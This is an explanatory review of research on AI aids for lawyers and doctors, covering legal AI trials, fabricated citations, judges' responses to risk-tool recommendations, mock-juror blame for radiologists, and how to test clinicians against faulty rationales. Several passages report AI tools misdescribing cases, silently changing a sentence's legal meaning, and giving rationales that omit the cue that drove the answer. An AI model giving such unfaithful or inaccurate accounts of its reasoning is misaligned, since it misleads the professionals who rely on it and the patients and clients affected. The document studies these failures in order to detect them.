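| Productivity gains | About 38% to 115% | 34% to 140% |
| Invented material | About as much as in work done without AI | Some |

The productivity figures come from an earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*. The published version reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the study, and the tools' makers provided only free access.

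The last row is encouraging for tools that link to sources. But Vincent and o1-preview differ in much more than their links, so the trial can't show that the links kept invented material out. The researchers counted the inventions left in the students' finished work, so Vincent may have produced fewer of them, or its links may have made them easier for students to catch. A firm would want to know which, because lawyers in a hurry could skip the links but would still benefit from a tool that invents less.

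### Use AI early, and be careful with late revisions

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 trial by Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues at the university's law school. They expected that students who let AI summarise the law would understand less when they later had to work without it. The trial involved about 100 students and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The time limits in the table come from Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, an account by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study.

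| Task | Time allowed | AI-first group | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | AI | No AI | The AI-first group's work was 50% to 70% better, and they finished sooner |
| Answer six questions without notes | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI | Early AI use did not reduce comprehension |
| Apply the rule to a client's problem | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI | The AI-first group did better |
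| Revise that second memo | 20 minutes | AI | AI | Weaker memos often improved, but stronger ones sometimes got worse |

The result in the third row surprised the researchers. In the American Arbitration Association podcast episode *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz's explanation is that AI helped students understand the rule and that they retained this understanding. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first memo, the later advantage disappeared, which fits his explanation.

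The result also fits a less interesting explanation. According to Midwest Frontier AI, students could consult their first memo while they wrote the second. The AI-first group therefore had better notes, and might have done better even if they had learned nothing extra. The questions they answered without notes are a cleaner test of learning, and the finding there was only that AI did no harm. That is still good news for a firm that worries about its junior lawyers, but it doesn't show that a junior who used AI would do better when answering a judge's question without help from the memo.

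The researchers told the AI-first group to upload the sources, ask for a summary, read the sources themselves, check the summary against them and ask follow-up questions. The result therefore applies to supervised use and provides little evidence about students who copy the summary without checking it.

For the last row, Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left deferred too much to the AI. The AI can change the meaning of a careful sentence without the writer noticing. For example, a student might write "No court in this state has decided whether such a clause is valid", and the AI might shorten it to "No court in this state has upheld such a clause". The second version reads better, but it suggests that courts have considered such clauses and rejected them.

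Chance could produce part of this pattern. A memo that scores very well has usually had some luck with its marker, so it tends to score lower on a second marking even if nothing important has changed, and weak memos tend to rise for the same reason. Everyone used AI for the revision, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the decline would have happened without it. In either case, it is sensible to follow Schwarcz's advice, reported in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, to use AI for narrow, well-defined parts of a project and to use it less when tired or close to a deadline.

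### What judges do with a recommendation

The closest thing to a wording experiment on practising legal professionals comes from Kentucky's bail courts. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a policy change in June 2011. Judges could already see whether an algorithm rated each defendant as a low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being arrested again. The new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk, but did not change how the algorithm calculated the ratings.

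With the new recommendation, decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Albright's estimate allows for changes among high-risk defendants, who didn't get the recommendation. The recommendation contained nothing new about the defendant, so it should have made no difference if judges cared only about the prediction.

Some of that rise occurred because the policy also obliged judges to consider the ratings, which some had been ignoring. To estimate how often judges had already been using the ratings, Albright looked at defendants close to the line between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation doesn't. A jump in leniency at that line shows that judges were using the rating. By this measure, they had used it in about 80% of cases before the policy. After correcting for this, Albright found that the recommendation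 itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. If judges had been lenient in 40 of every 100 such cases, they would now be lenient in 52 to 56.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to judges, because whoever designed it would take some of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it, since judges may also have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted. A vendor's heading doesn't carry the state's authority, so it would probably influence a lawyer less. The study measured what judges did, but didn't test whether they noticed when a rating was wrong.

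Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find smaller effects elsewhere. In the first randomised field trial of a risk tool in court, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time but made about as many mistakes as judges who decided without them. The review concludes that the evidence doesn't suggest overreliance. That may be too generous, because these figures don't distinguish judges who deferred to the tool from those who would have agreed with it anyway. Frequent disagreement also doesn't mean that judges reject the right recommendations.

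Another study in the review suggests that whether overriding an algorithm helps depends on which extra facts the judge uses. Some of its 62 judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations, and they were less likely to release defendants facing violent charges or aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.

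Even an accurate explanation may not help. In *If it didn’t happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues showed eight sitting US judges recommendations from a risk tool that their courts already used. The judges then saw how each recommendation would change if one fact about the defendant were different, such as the number of earlier convictions. The researchers found these changes by running the tool's own formula on altered facts, so the explanations were accurate about how it worked.

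The explanations changed none of the judges' decisions. At first the judges mistook the hypothetical facts for real ones. Once they understood, they ignored the explanations because they saw their job as deciding about the actual defendant, not evaluating the tool. Coaching made no difference. Eight people are too few to rule out occasional benefits, but their reactions were strikingly alike.

Training can change what judges use an AI tool for. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to one of three groups. The first got JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, with training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT with only a general course on technology and law, and the third got the course alone. The trained group used the tool about four times as much as the second group. They also used it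 more for improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where a false answer is more likely and takes longer to check.

District courts with median exposure to trained judges with access resolved 6.3% more cases. Appeals fell slightly, which is reassuring but only a rough sign of quality. That figure doesn't capture parties who can't afford to appeal or whose lawyers also miss a false citation.

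### When a tool cites sources and is still wrong

Vendors have sometimes promised more than their linked citations can deliver. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested research tools from LexisNexis, which had guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations, and from Thomson Reuters. Each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. These figures are for 2024 products, so a firm choosing a tool now should ask for results from the current version on questions in its own area of law.

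As Midwest Frontier AI points out, hallucinations include false quotations and wrong summaries of real court decisions, as well as invented cases. When only the quotation or summary is wrong, the link to the decision still works, so a reader who checks only that it opens will miss the error.

A newer test covers general chatbots instead of source-linked tools. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that leading models did well on established principles of Indian contract law and on older cases, but failed on changes Parliament made in 2018. The rate of confident errors reached 31.7%. One likely reason is that models train on decades of writing about the old rules and only a few years about the new ones. A confident tone is therefore a particularly bad guide to accuracy when the law has recently changed.

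The same researchers surveyed 380 law students. Those who had come across a fabricated citation reported checking more often. Finding one may have taught them to check, but people who check more are also more likely to find one. The survey also relied on the students' own accounts of their habits.

### Check one citation

Suppose the lawyer asks a tool to argue that clause 14, which leaves her client's liability unlimited, is unenforceable. The draft includes the sentence "Courts in this state refuse to hold small businesses to unlimited liability" and cites *Marsh v. Delaney Freight* (2011), a case invented for this example. She needs to find out four things.

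| Question | What she does | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | She looks up the citation in a legal database. | It exists, and the names, court and year are right. |
| Does it support the sentence? | She reads the passage and the facts of the case. | The court refused to enforce one clause, because the other company had hidden it in small print. |
| Is it still good law? | She runs it through a citator, a service that lists later decisions about a case, and looks for new statutes. | No court has overruled it. But a 2019 statute allows unlimited liability if the clause is in bold type, as clause 14 is. |
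| Does anything contradict it? | She searches for the cases her opponent would cite. | In 2022, the state's highest court enforced a similar clause between two businesses. |

A tool that checked only whether the case existed would have given this citation a green tick. After four checks, the most she can say is that a court once refused to enforce a hidden clause, and her client's clause isn't hidden. She should probably drop the argument and advise the client to negotiate a limit. If she goes to court, US ethics rules generally require her to disclose the 2022 decision if her opponent doesn't, because it binds the court and directly opposes her client's position.

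She shouldn't use another chatbot for the first check. Midwest Frontier AI reports that Google's AI summaries can describe a nonexistent case in detail from its citation alone, even when the search results show that the case doesn't exist.

All four checks work even if the rationale is unfaithful, but some take more effort than others. The first takes a minute, and a link to the right passage makes the second much quicker. The fourth has no obvious end, because the reader is looking for something the draft leaves out. Readers are also worst at finding omissions, as the earlier experiments with planted omissions showed.

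Checking can use up the time that AI saves. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, Schwarcz writes that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing the work directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers. He thinks newer tools are changing this. A firm can tell whether AI saves it time by timing the whole job, from the first prompt to the last check, not just the drafting.

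### Does calling it a draft change the duty to verify?

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 is the main national guidance for US lawyers on using generative AI. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) summarises it as requiring lawyers to know the risks, verify all outputs and supervise how others use the tools. The opinion is advisory, but courts have binding rules. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Some judges also require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or confirm that they have checked its output.

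The vendor's label doesn't change the lawyer's duty, which arises because she puts the argument before the court. If *Marsh v. Delaney Freight* didn't exist, "The software called it a suggestion" would be no defence. If anything, it would be an admission that she ignored a warning. The label "Verified citation" wouldn't excuse her either, although it might give her a complaint against the vendor.

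A tracker cited in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* had recorded 1,345 incidents of fabricated citations by April 2026, involving 509 lawyers, 803 people representing themselves and 16 judges. Suttle's *Judge Dread?* cites a database with 1,598 cases. We can't calculate an error rate from these counts without knowing how many filings used AI, and the counts include only what courts noticed.

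The consequences vary. Midwest Frontier AI lists a Colorado lawyer who blamed an intern and was temporarily suspended, and lawyers in New York and Iowa who had to pay money after using AI in place of a paid legal database. In 2026, a federal prosecutor in North Carolina with a 30-year career resigned after reportedly using AI to catch up on a filing. Lawyers are most tempted to skip a check when they are short of time or resources, as these lawyers were, and a heading doesn't give them more time.

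The word "draft" might still affect how carefully a colleague reads. The low ratings for AI-labelled documents in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* don't show whether it does, because a reader can dislike a document without checking it carefully. The researchers also worry that this dislike could lead a judge to reject a valid claim because she knows that software drafted it.

The label would be more useful if it described the state of the work. "AI draft" identifies only where the text came from. If the label were "AI draft: 3 of 11 citations checked", a supervising partner could see that eight citations still need checking and ask who checked the other three.

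### Legal advice for people without a lawyer

Most of the people in the tracker had no lawyer, and nobody had trained them to use a citator. *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, studied how the public responds to warnings. Of more than 900 participants, 21% had already asked a chatbot for legal advice, and the vast majority of them had found the advice credible and acted on it.

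Before reading a legal scenario and discussing it with a chatbot, some participants saw a weak, medium or strong warning, others saw a claim about GPT-4's performance on the bar exam, and a control group saw neither. The warnings, which resembled those on popular chatbots, did not significantly reduce trust or reliance. Stronger warnings seemed to have a slightly larger effect, but the results were inconclusive. The bar exam claim did not significantly affect trust either.

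The thesis changed the text around the advice, so it is closer to a test of framing than any of the law-student trials. But a firm can't infer from it how its lawyers would respond to the same warnings. A lawyer knows what a misdescribed case looks like and risks her licence if she files one, while a tenant facing eviction may have no other source of advice. For a public chatbot, a specific next step, such as the phone number of a free legal clinic, may help users more than another sentence about possible errors, though the thesis didn't test that.

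### Make unfinished work look unfinished

A legal research tool should meet the same conditions as any display headed "Evidence" and also show when someone last checked that the law was current. Its list of contrary authority will sometimes be incomplete, so "Contrary cases found" is a safer heading than "Contrary cases". A plain description of each case suits research better than a recommendation.

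In a first draft, the interface could show a blank where a sentence lacks a supporting citation, instead of a smooth phrase such as "courts have long held". Each citation could stay marked as unchecked until a named person had answered the four questions. This is less pleasant to read than a clean page, partly by design. The firm should watch for people clearing the marks without opening the cases, as doctors do with prompts that have become routine.

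Revision calls for more restraint, since a strong memo may need no rewriting. The tool should show every change against the original, and the lawyer should ask it to fix something specific, such as repeated points or unclear sentences. The tool could also highlight any edit to words like "may", "must", "unless" and "has not decided", since a small change to one can alter the legal claim.

When a lawyer asks for a prediction of a client's chances, she should run the question again without the partner's note to see whether the answer depended on it. She can also ask for the strongest argument for each side before seeing any overall estimate. None of these designs has been trialled with practising lawyers, so a firm should try them on a few matters before buying them for everyone.

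## Anticipate how jurors and patients assign blame

Even with a well-designed tool, doctors and lawyers will make mistakes, and other people will decide who was at fault. Suppose the emergency doctor sees "Pulmonary embolism likely", disagrees and treats the woman for pneumonia. She dies of a clot. Her family sues the doctor, and the jury learns that the AI was right.

The legal standard is the care that a competent doctor would have given in the same situation, so being wrong doesn't by itself make the doctor negligent. According to *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Canadian courts compare her with "a reasonable and prudent physician in similar circumstances", allowing for her specialty, training and resources. Courts in the United States have traditionally compared her care with what doctors customarily do, though some jurisdictions now use what a reasonable physician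 would do. If a competent colleague could easily have missed the clot too, the doctor may not be negligent.

An abnormality on a scan looks obvious once somebody has pointed it out. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes how hard it then is to persuade jurors that a trained radiologist could have missed it without being at fault. A correct AI warning could make this hindsight bias worse, because it shows that the abnormality was detectable at the time.

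Researchers study these judgements with mock jurors, who read a short invented case and say whether the doctor was at fault. Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and deliberate, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. Mock verdicts are therefore evidence of whom people blame, not of what courts will decide. They still matter to hospitals because lawyers negotiate settlements with the likely verdict in mind.

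### Accepting or rejecting a recommended dose

In March 2020, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked US adults to judge a doctor treating a woman for ovarian cancer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the woman in every version. The 1,356 participants in the main analysis rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision.

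In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide whether a doctor was negligent.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
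|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted the nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected the nonstandard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper gives the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which must be a misprint on a seven-point scale.)

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who used the nonstandard dose when the AI had recommended the standard one, which went against both the AI and ordinary practice. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, the doctor had to go against either the AI or ordinary practice. In that case, Americans in 2020 slightly preferred the doctor who followed the AI, but none of the later groups showed a significant preference.

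Tacconelli and colleagues present their US results as a replication. The pattern is similar, but the penalty for rejecting the standard dose fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. The question's wording also changed a little, so the drop doesn't prove that Americans had become more tolerant of doctors who overrule an AI. Still, a hospital shouldn't rely on the larger 2020 figure.

They also conclude that people judged accepting and rejecting the nonstandard dose as equally reasonable. This fits the US result, where the 90% confidence interval rules out a preference for accepting larger than about 0.4 points. For the German physicians, the interval extends to 0.67 points, almost as large as their penalty for rejecting the standard dose, so court experts might care more about this choice than the conclusion suggests.

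Neither experiment included a doctor who worked without AI, so the ratings can't show whether accepting the AI's advice protected doctors or rejecting it made people judge them more harshly.

### When the AI caught what the radiologist missed

An experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, included the missing comparison. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or signs of lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the case. Participants then answered yes or no to one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (Cheng and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). The table shows how many answered "no" in four of the versions.

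| What participants read | Brain bleed (652 people in all) | Lung cancer (682 people in all) |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

In the fifth version, participants read that the AI had found the abnormality and that half of its alarms were false. They blamed the radiologist less often than participants who read that the AI had found it but weren't told its error rate.

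The first two rows help explain the chemotherapy results. In the brain case, the gap in blame between the radiologist who disagreed with the AI and the one who agreed with it was 22.9 percentage points. Disagreeing added 16.6 points of blame compared with having no AI. Agreeing may have reduced blame by the other 6.3 points, but this effect was not statistically significant. The lung case shows the same pattern. So doctors can be blamed more for overruling an AI that later proves right, but may not be blamed much less when the AI made the same mistake they did.

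The cancer doctor in one experiment could defend rejecting the AI's dose by pointing to standard practice, but the radiologist in the other had no such defence, because missing a brain bleed is not standard care. The doctor in the clot case may have a partial defence if hospital guidelines support her decision, for example because the D-dimer was normal.

### What error rates do to a verdict

The 1% in the table is the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clears that are wrong. The 50% in the fifth version is its false discovery rate, the share of its alarms that are false. The same tool can have both rates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 41 of those and 41 scans without one. Half of its alarms are false. It clears the other 918 scans, and 9 of those, about 1%, show a bleed.

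Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think AI is "magic" and have more sympathy for doctors who contradict it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the result for false alarms, but it fits the other result less well, because someone who hears that 99% of an AI's all-clears are right has learned that it is very reliable. Perhaps those participants thought a radiologist could be forgiven for missing what such a good system had also missed. The evidence for this effect comes mainly from the brain case. With roughly 136 people in each group, the seven-point drop in the lung case could easily be due to chance.

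Jurors could also wrongly conclude that a tool's high share of false alarms excuses a radiologist for ignoring an alarm. Those errors are a reason not to obey every alarm, but if half of the alarms are false, a flagged scan still has a 50% chance of showing a bleed, and a competent radiologist would look at it very carefully.

In a real trial, each side could choose the figure that suits it. The family's lawyer might say that the tool is right 99% of the time when it clears a patient, even though it raised an alarm in this case. A hospital will be better able to respond if it has records of how often the tool's alarms and its clearances are each right, for its own patients and the current version of the software.

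### Reading the scan before and after the AI

Bernstein's team then tested whether the order of work affects blame, in a study that *Nature Health* published in March 2026. They used the brain case again, with a radiologist who overlooked a bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible brain damage. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint, gives the results for 282 participants:

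| How the radiologist worked | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
| Read it without the AI, then again with the AI's result | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

This is a large difference, and the first figure is close to the 72.9% in the earlier experiment. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes participants as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, though 41% is more accurate. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is about the same as when the radiologist had no AI. On this evidence, reading the scan before seeing the AI's result could remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with it.

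The radiologist in the second group looked at the scan twice and formed an opinion before the AI could influence her. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered to participants. If the early opinion mattered, a doctor could get the same benefit by typing a diagnosis before the tool's answer appears, which takes seconds. If the extra effort mattered, the doctor might need to do a full second reading. We also don't know whether two readings reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality too.

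People blamed the radiologist less when the work looked more careful, even though the patient suffered the same injury in both versions. Experiments give only modest support for the idea that doctors are more accurate when they answer before seeing the AI, so a hospital that adopts this order could reduce blame more than harm. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein calls the extra reading time a trade-off that each practice has to weigh for itself. In weighing it, the hospital should count missed bleeds as well as legal claims.

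### When people blame the hospital

The radiologist experiments covered only the doctor, but patients can also complain about the hospital or sue it. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two studies of how people respond to the hospital. In the first, people held a hospital more responsible for an injury, and were more likely to pursue legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was.

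This seems to conflict with the radiology results, where people didn't blame the doctor more when an AI made the same mistake. But a hospital chooses its software, so people may still hold the hospital responsible for the AI's mistakes.

The second study compared three ways for a doctor and an AI to work together:

- **Autonomous.** The AI does the main task and the doctor has a limited oversight role.
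- **Sequential.** The AI produces an answer, which the doctor then reviews or builds on.
- **Interactive.** The doctor makes her own assessment and actively combines it with the AI's.

People held the hospital less responsible, and were less likely to complain, when they read that the doctor and AI had worked interactively. A nominal human check protected the hospital less than full involvement by the doctor.

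The researchers suggest that hospitals present AI as part of a collaborative clinical process. That is good advice only if the description is true. If doctors approve the tool's answers in a few seconds, calling this "collaboration" might improve the hospital's reputation at first, but a patient's lawyer could obtain the records of how long each doctor spent and use them to challenge the claim.

Surveys also suggest that people expect the professional to remain responsible. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, 77.4% of respondents held the clinician responsible for an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution (they could name more than one). One patient quoted in *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* said, "The AI is not responsible; that’s just a tool." Other patients in that review weren't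 sure who would be accountable and wanted a way to challenge a mistaken AI judgement.

### Where blame for the AI goes

Some people blame the AI itself. A court can't make software pay damages, so jurors who want to blame it have to decide which people or companies should bear its share.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested this with 199 US mock jurors. Each judged two of four cases, such as a chatbot leaking a manuscript or an AI deleting a business's data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

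About 36% of participants had given the AI some of the blame in at least one case. Three of them started with the same division in the manuscript case but reassigned the AI's 15% differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
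| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved all of the AI's share to the company. Participant B kept the shares of the company, user and victim in roughly the same proportions to one another. Participant C reduced the company's share and put more blame on the victim and user. In a state that deducts the victim's share of fault from compensation, Participant C's change would cut the award for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000.

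Nguyen and colleagues report that blame "leaked" to the victim or user in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI. This figure rests on the assumption that the company should take the AI's entire share, so it includes participant B as well as C. A stricter measure, which includes only people who gave the victim or user more than a proportional share, gives 27%. The user got more than a proportional share in 16 of 95 answers (17%).

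If jurors in a malpractice case did the same, they could assign a doctor some of the blame they would rather place on the software. But none of the study's four cases involved professional malpractice. The study also had no comparison group that divided the blame twice without hearing about the AI's legal status, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

The user's share of the blame may also depend on how much control she seems to have had. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), people read about an AI that made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. They blamed the user more when she had told the AI to hack the accounts, and the AI more when it had chosen to do so. Mentioning the developer's role also made the user seem less of a cause. Hacking is very different from a disputed diagnosis, but explaining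 how the vendor built the tool might similarly make a doctor seem less of a cause.

### What a stored rationale could show a jury

These experiments tested the effects of disagreement with an AI, the order of work, error rates and descriptions of how doctors and AI collaborate. No known experiment has tested whether the label on a rationale changes how jurors assign blame, so the claims about labels below are inferences.

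A rationale can outlast the decision it was meant to support. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on stored images, and a hospital could store the clot tool's three sentences in the same way. If the case went to court, both sides could use them:

| What happened | What the family's lawyer could say | What the doctor's lawyer could say |
|---|---|---|
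| The doctor rejected the diagnosis of a clot, and it was right. | The screen named the disease and gave three true facts that supported it. | She considered those facts and recorded that the D-dimer was normal. |
| The doctor accepted the diagnosis of a clot, and it was wrong. | The chest X-ray showed signs of infection, and she didn't open it. | The screen listed only findings that fit a clot. |

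The label might affect the first of these arguments. "She ignored the evidence" sounds worse than "She declined a suggestion", even though the text on the screen is the same under either label. Under "Model's reasoning", jurors might imagine a second expert who examined the case and reached the right answer independently. That impression would be false if the model had only picked up the triage doctor's order for a lung scan. The doctor's lawyer would need somebody to test the tool and explain the result, which is another reason for hospitals to keep faithfulness tests on file.

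There are good reasons to think the label would matter little. Jurors are supposed to compare the doctor with a competent peer, and an expert witness can tell them that a competent doctor wouldn't change a diagnosis because of a heading. The heart rate, operation and swollen calf are also in the medical record, so the family's lawyer can point to them whatever the vendor called them. And jurors may be so strongly affected by the AI being right that they barely notice how it presented its answer.

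A softer label such as "Suggestion" could even lead jurors to blame the doctor more for a bad decision, if it makes clear that she was free to decide. A notice that makes her fully responsible could have the same effect, and when Liu and Wu tested such a notice, it made almost no difference to physicians' accuracy. For lawyers, the label probably matters even less, because they have a duty to verify citations regardless of the label. A vendor shouldn't advertise any of these labels as legal protection.

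### Does fear of blame make doctors agree with the AI?

If people blame doctors more for overruling an AI that turns out to be right, doctors may start agreeing with it to protect themselves. Grayson Baird, who worked on the *Nature Health* study, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree because the consequences of being wrong are too serious. This caution then leads to unnecessary scans and anxiety for patients.

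The closest test of this defensive agreement is small. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. The radiologists had no AI in the first session, and in the later ones they saw results from a fake AI that was wrong about 12 X-rays. The researchers told them in one session that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they wouldn't.

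| When the AI was wrong | No AI | AI results deleted | AI results kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed a cancer | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

The radiologists agreed with the AI's false alarms slightly more often when they expected any disagreement to be recorded. They also missed more cancers, but that difference was not statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with an AI whose results are on file seems legally safer.

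However, the analysis covered only five radiologists and eight false alarms, or 40 decisions per session, so a difference of 5.5 percentage points is about two decisions. The researchers excluded a sixth radiologist, who hadn't noticed that the instructions about keeping results differed. The radiologists knew that nobody could sue them over an experiment. Fear of a real lawsuit could have a larger effect, or the small difference here could have come from wanting to look competent to colleagues. The wrong results did far more damage than the prospect of keeping them.

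Other evidence is mixed. Albright's explanation for the Kentucky judges is similar to defensive agreement, because some of the blame for a bad release could fall on the state's recommendation. Some trauma providers in Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment worried about the legal consequences of overriding a recommendation. But the Danish physicians studied by Huang and colleagues gave an AI's test result too little weight, and none mentioned liability when they explained why.

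Fear of blame can also make doctors avoid AI. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewees were less willing to rely on AI because they didn't know who would be liable if it was wrong. One psychiatrist said every AI-assisted decision felt "like standing on sand". Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems*, cite research showing that doctors who worry about malpractice order more tests and refer more patients to specialists. They warn that these doctors may also stop using an AI if it seems legally risky.

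So the emergency doctor who doubts the AI's diagnosis of a clot can protect herself from blame in at least three ways. She can accept the diagnosis, order a scan she thinks is unnecessary, or stop using the tool. A hospital that tracks only how often doctors agree with the AI would miss the last two. It should also check whether doctors order more scans after disagreeing with the tool, and whether some have stopped using it.

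### Keep a record of the disagreement

Deleting the tool's answers would do more harm than good, even though the radiologists agreed with fewer false alarms when they expected the answers to be deleted. The safety team needs the answers to find out what went wrong, and an injured patient may need them to show that the tool or hospital was at fault. Mansi and Riedl argue that designers should make AI explanations useful to patients' legal representatives as well as to doctors. Deleting the answers could also break the rules on medical records and look like a cover-up.

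It would be better if the hospital also stored the doctor's first diagnosis, the time she entered it and her reason for departing from the AI's answer, such as "D-dimer normal, infection on X-ray". It should save the screen exactly as she saw it, including the label and any notice of missing results, because a later software update could change them. Jurors could then see what she knew at the time instead of judging her only by what the AI got right. The double-reading result suggests that evidence of independent thought might help her, though nobody has tested whether a written reason changes mock jurors' judgments.

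The record could also hurt her. If it shows that she dismissed the warning after two seconds and typed "x" as her reason, the family's lawyer will want the jury to see that too.

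## Test whether professionals catch wrong and unfaithful rationales

To find out whether doctors catch more of the tool's mistakes under the heading "Evidence" than under "Model's reasoning", a hospital has to give them cases with known answers and change only the heading. A doctor's written reason, such as "D-dimer normal, infection on X-ray", isn't enough because it only shows how one doctor handled one patient. A law firm could run the same kind of test on its lawyers.

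### Choose the cases

The test should use old cases with settled answers. A hospital could use cases in which scans or the patient's later course confirmed the diagnosis. A law firm could use questions on which two senior lawyers independently agreed. For example, each reader might judge 40 cases, with the tool right in 32 of them.

| Kind of case | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound rationale | 24 | She has a clot, and the heart rate, operation and swollen calf are all as stated. |
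| Right answer, faulty rationale | 8 | She has a clot, but the knee operation was years ago. |
| Wrong answer, obvious fault | 4 | She has pneumonia, and the rationale gives a heart rate of 112 when the chart shows 72. |
| Wrong answer, plausible rationale | 4 | She has pneumonia. Every stated fact is true, but the rationale omits her normal D-dimer. |

Rationales with obvious faults show whether readers compare the rationale with the chart at all, and plausible ones show whether they look for what is missing. The tool's past mistakes make better test cases than invented ones.

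Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, used a similar division. They asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge an AI's findings on 80 chest X-rays each. The AI was wrong about 30% of the time, and three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was. Participants saw no explanation, a heat map, a written explanation or both, so the explanation's content and format varied but its label did not.

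Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays. But when the AI was wrong, readers with only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this. Asking the readers would also have misled it, because they ranked the written explanations highest.

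To test whether readers catch unfaithful rationales, the hospital needs a separate set of perhaps eight cases, because none of the four kinds of case does this. In each, the record contains a cue, such as an order for a lung scan, that the rationale doesn't mention. The testers have already run the tool with and without the order, and deleting it changes the answer in four cases but not in the other four. After each case, readers say whether the tool would have given the same answer if nobody had ordered the scan.

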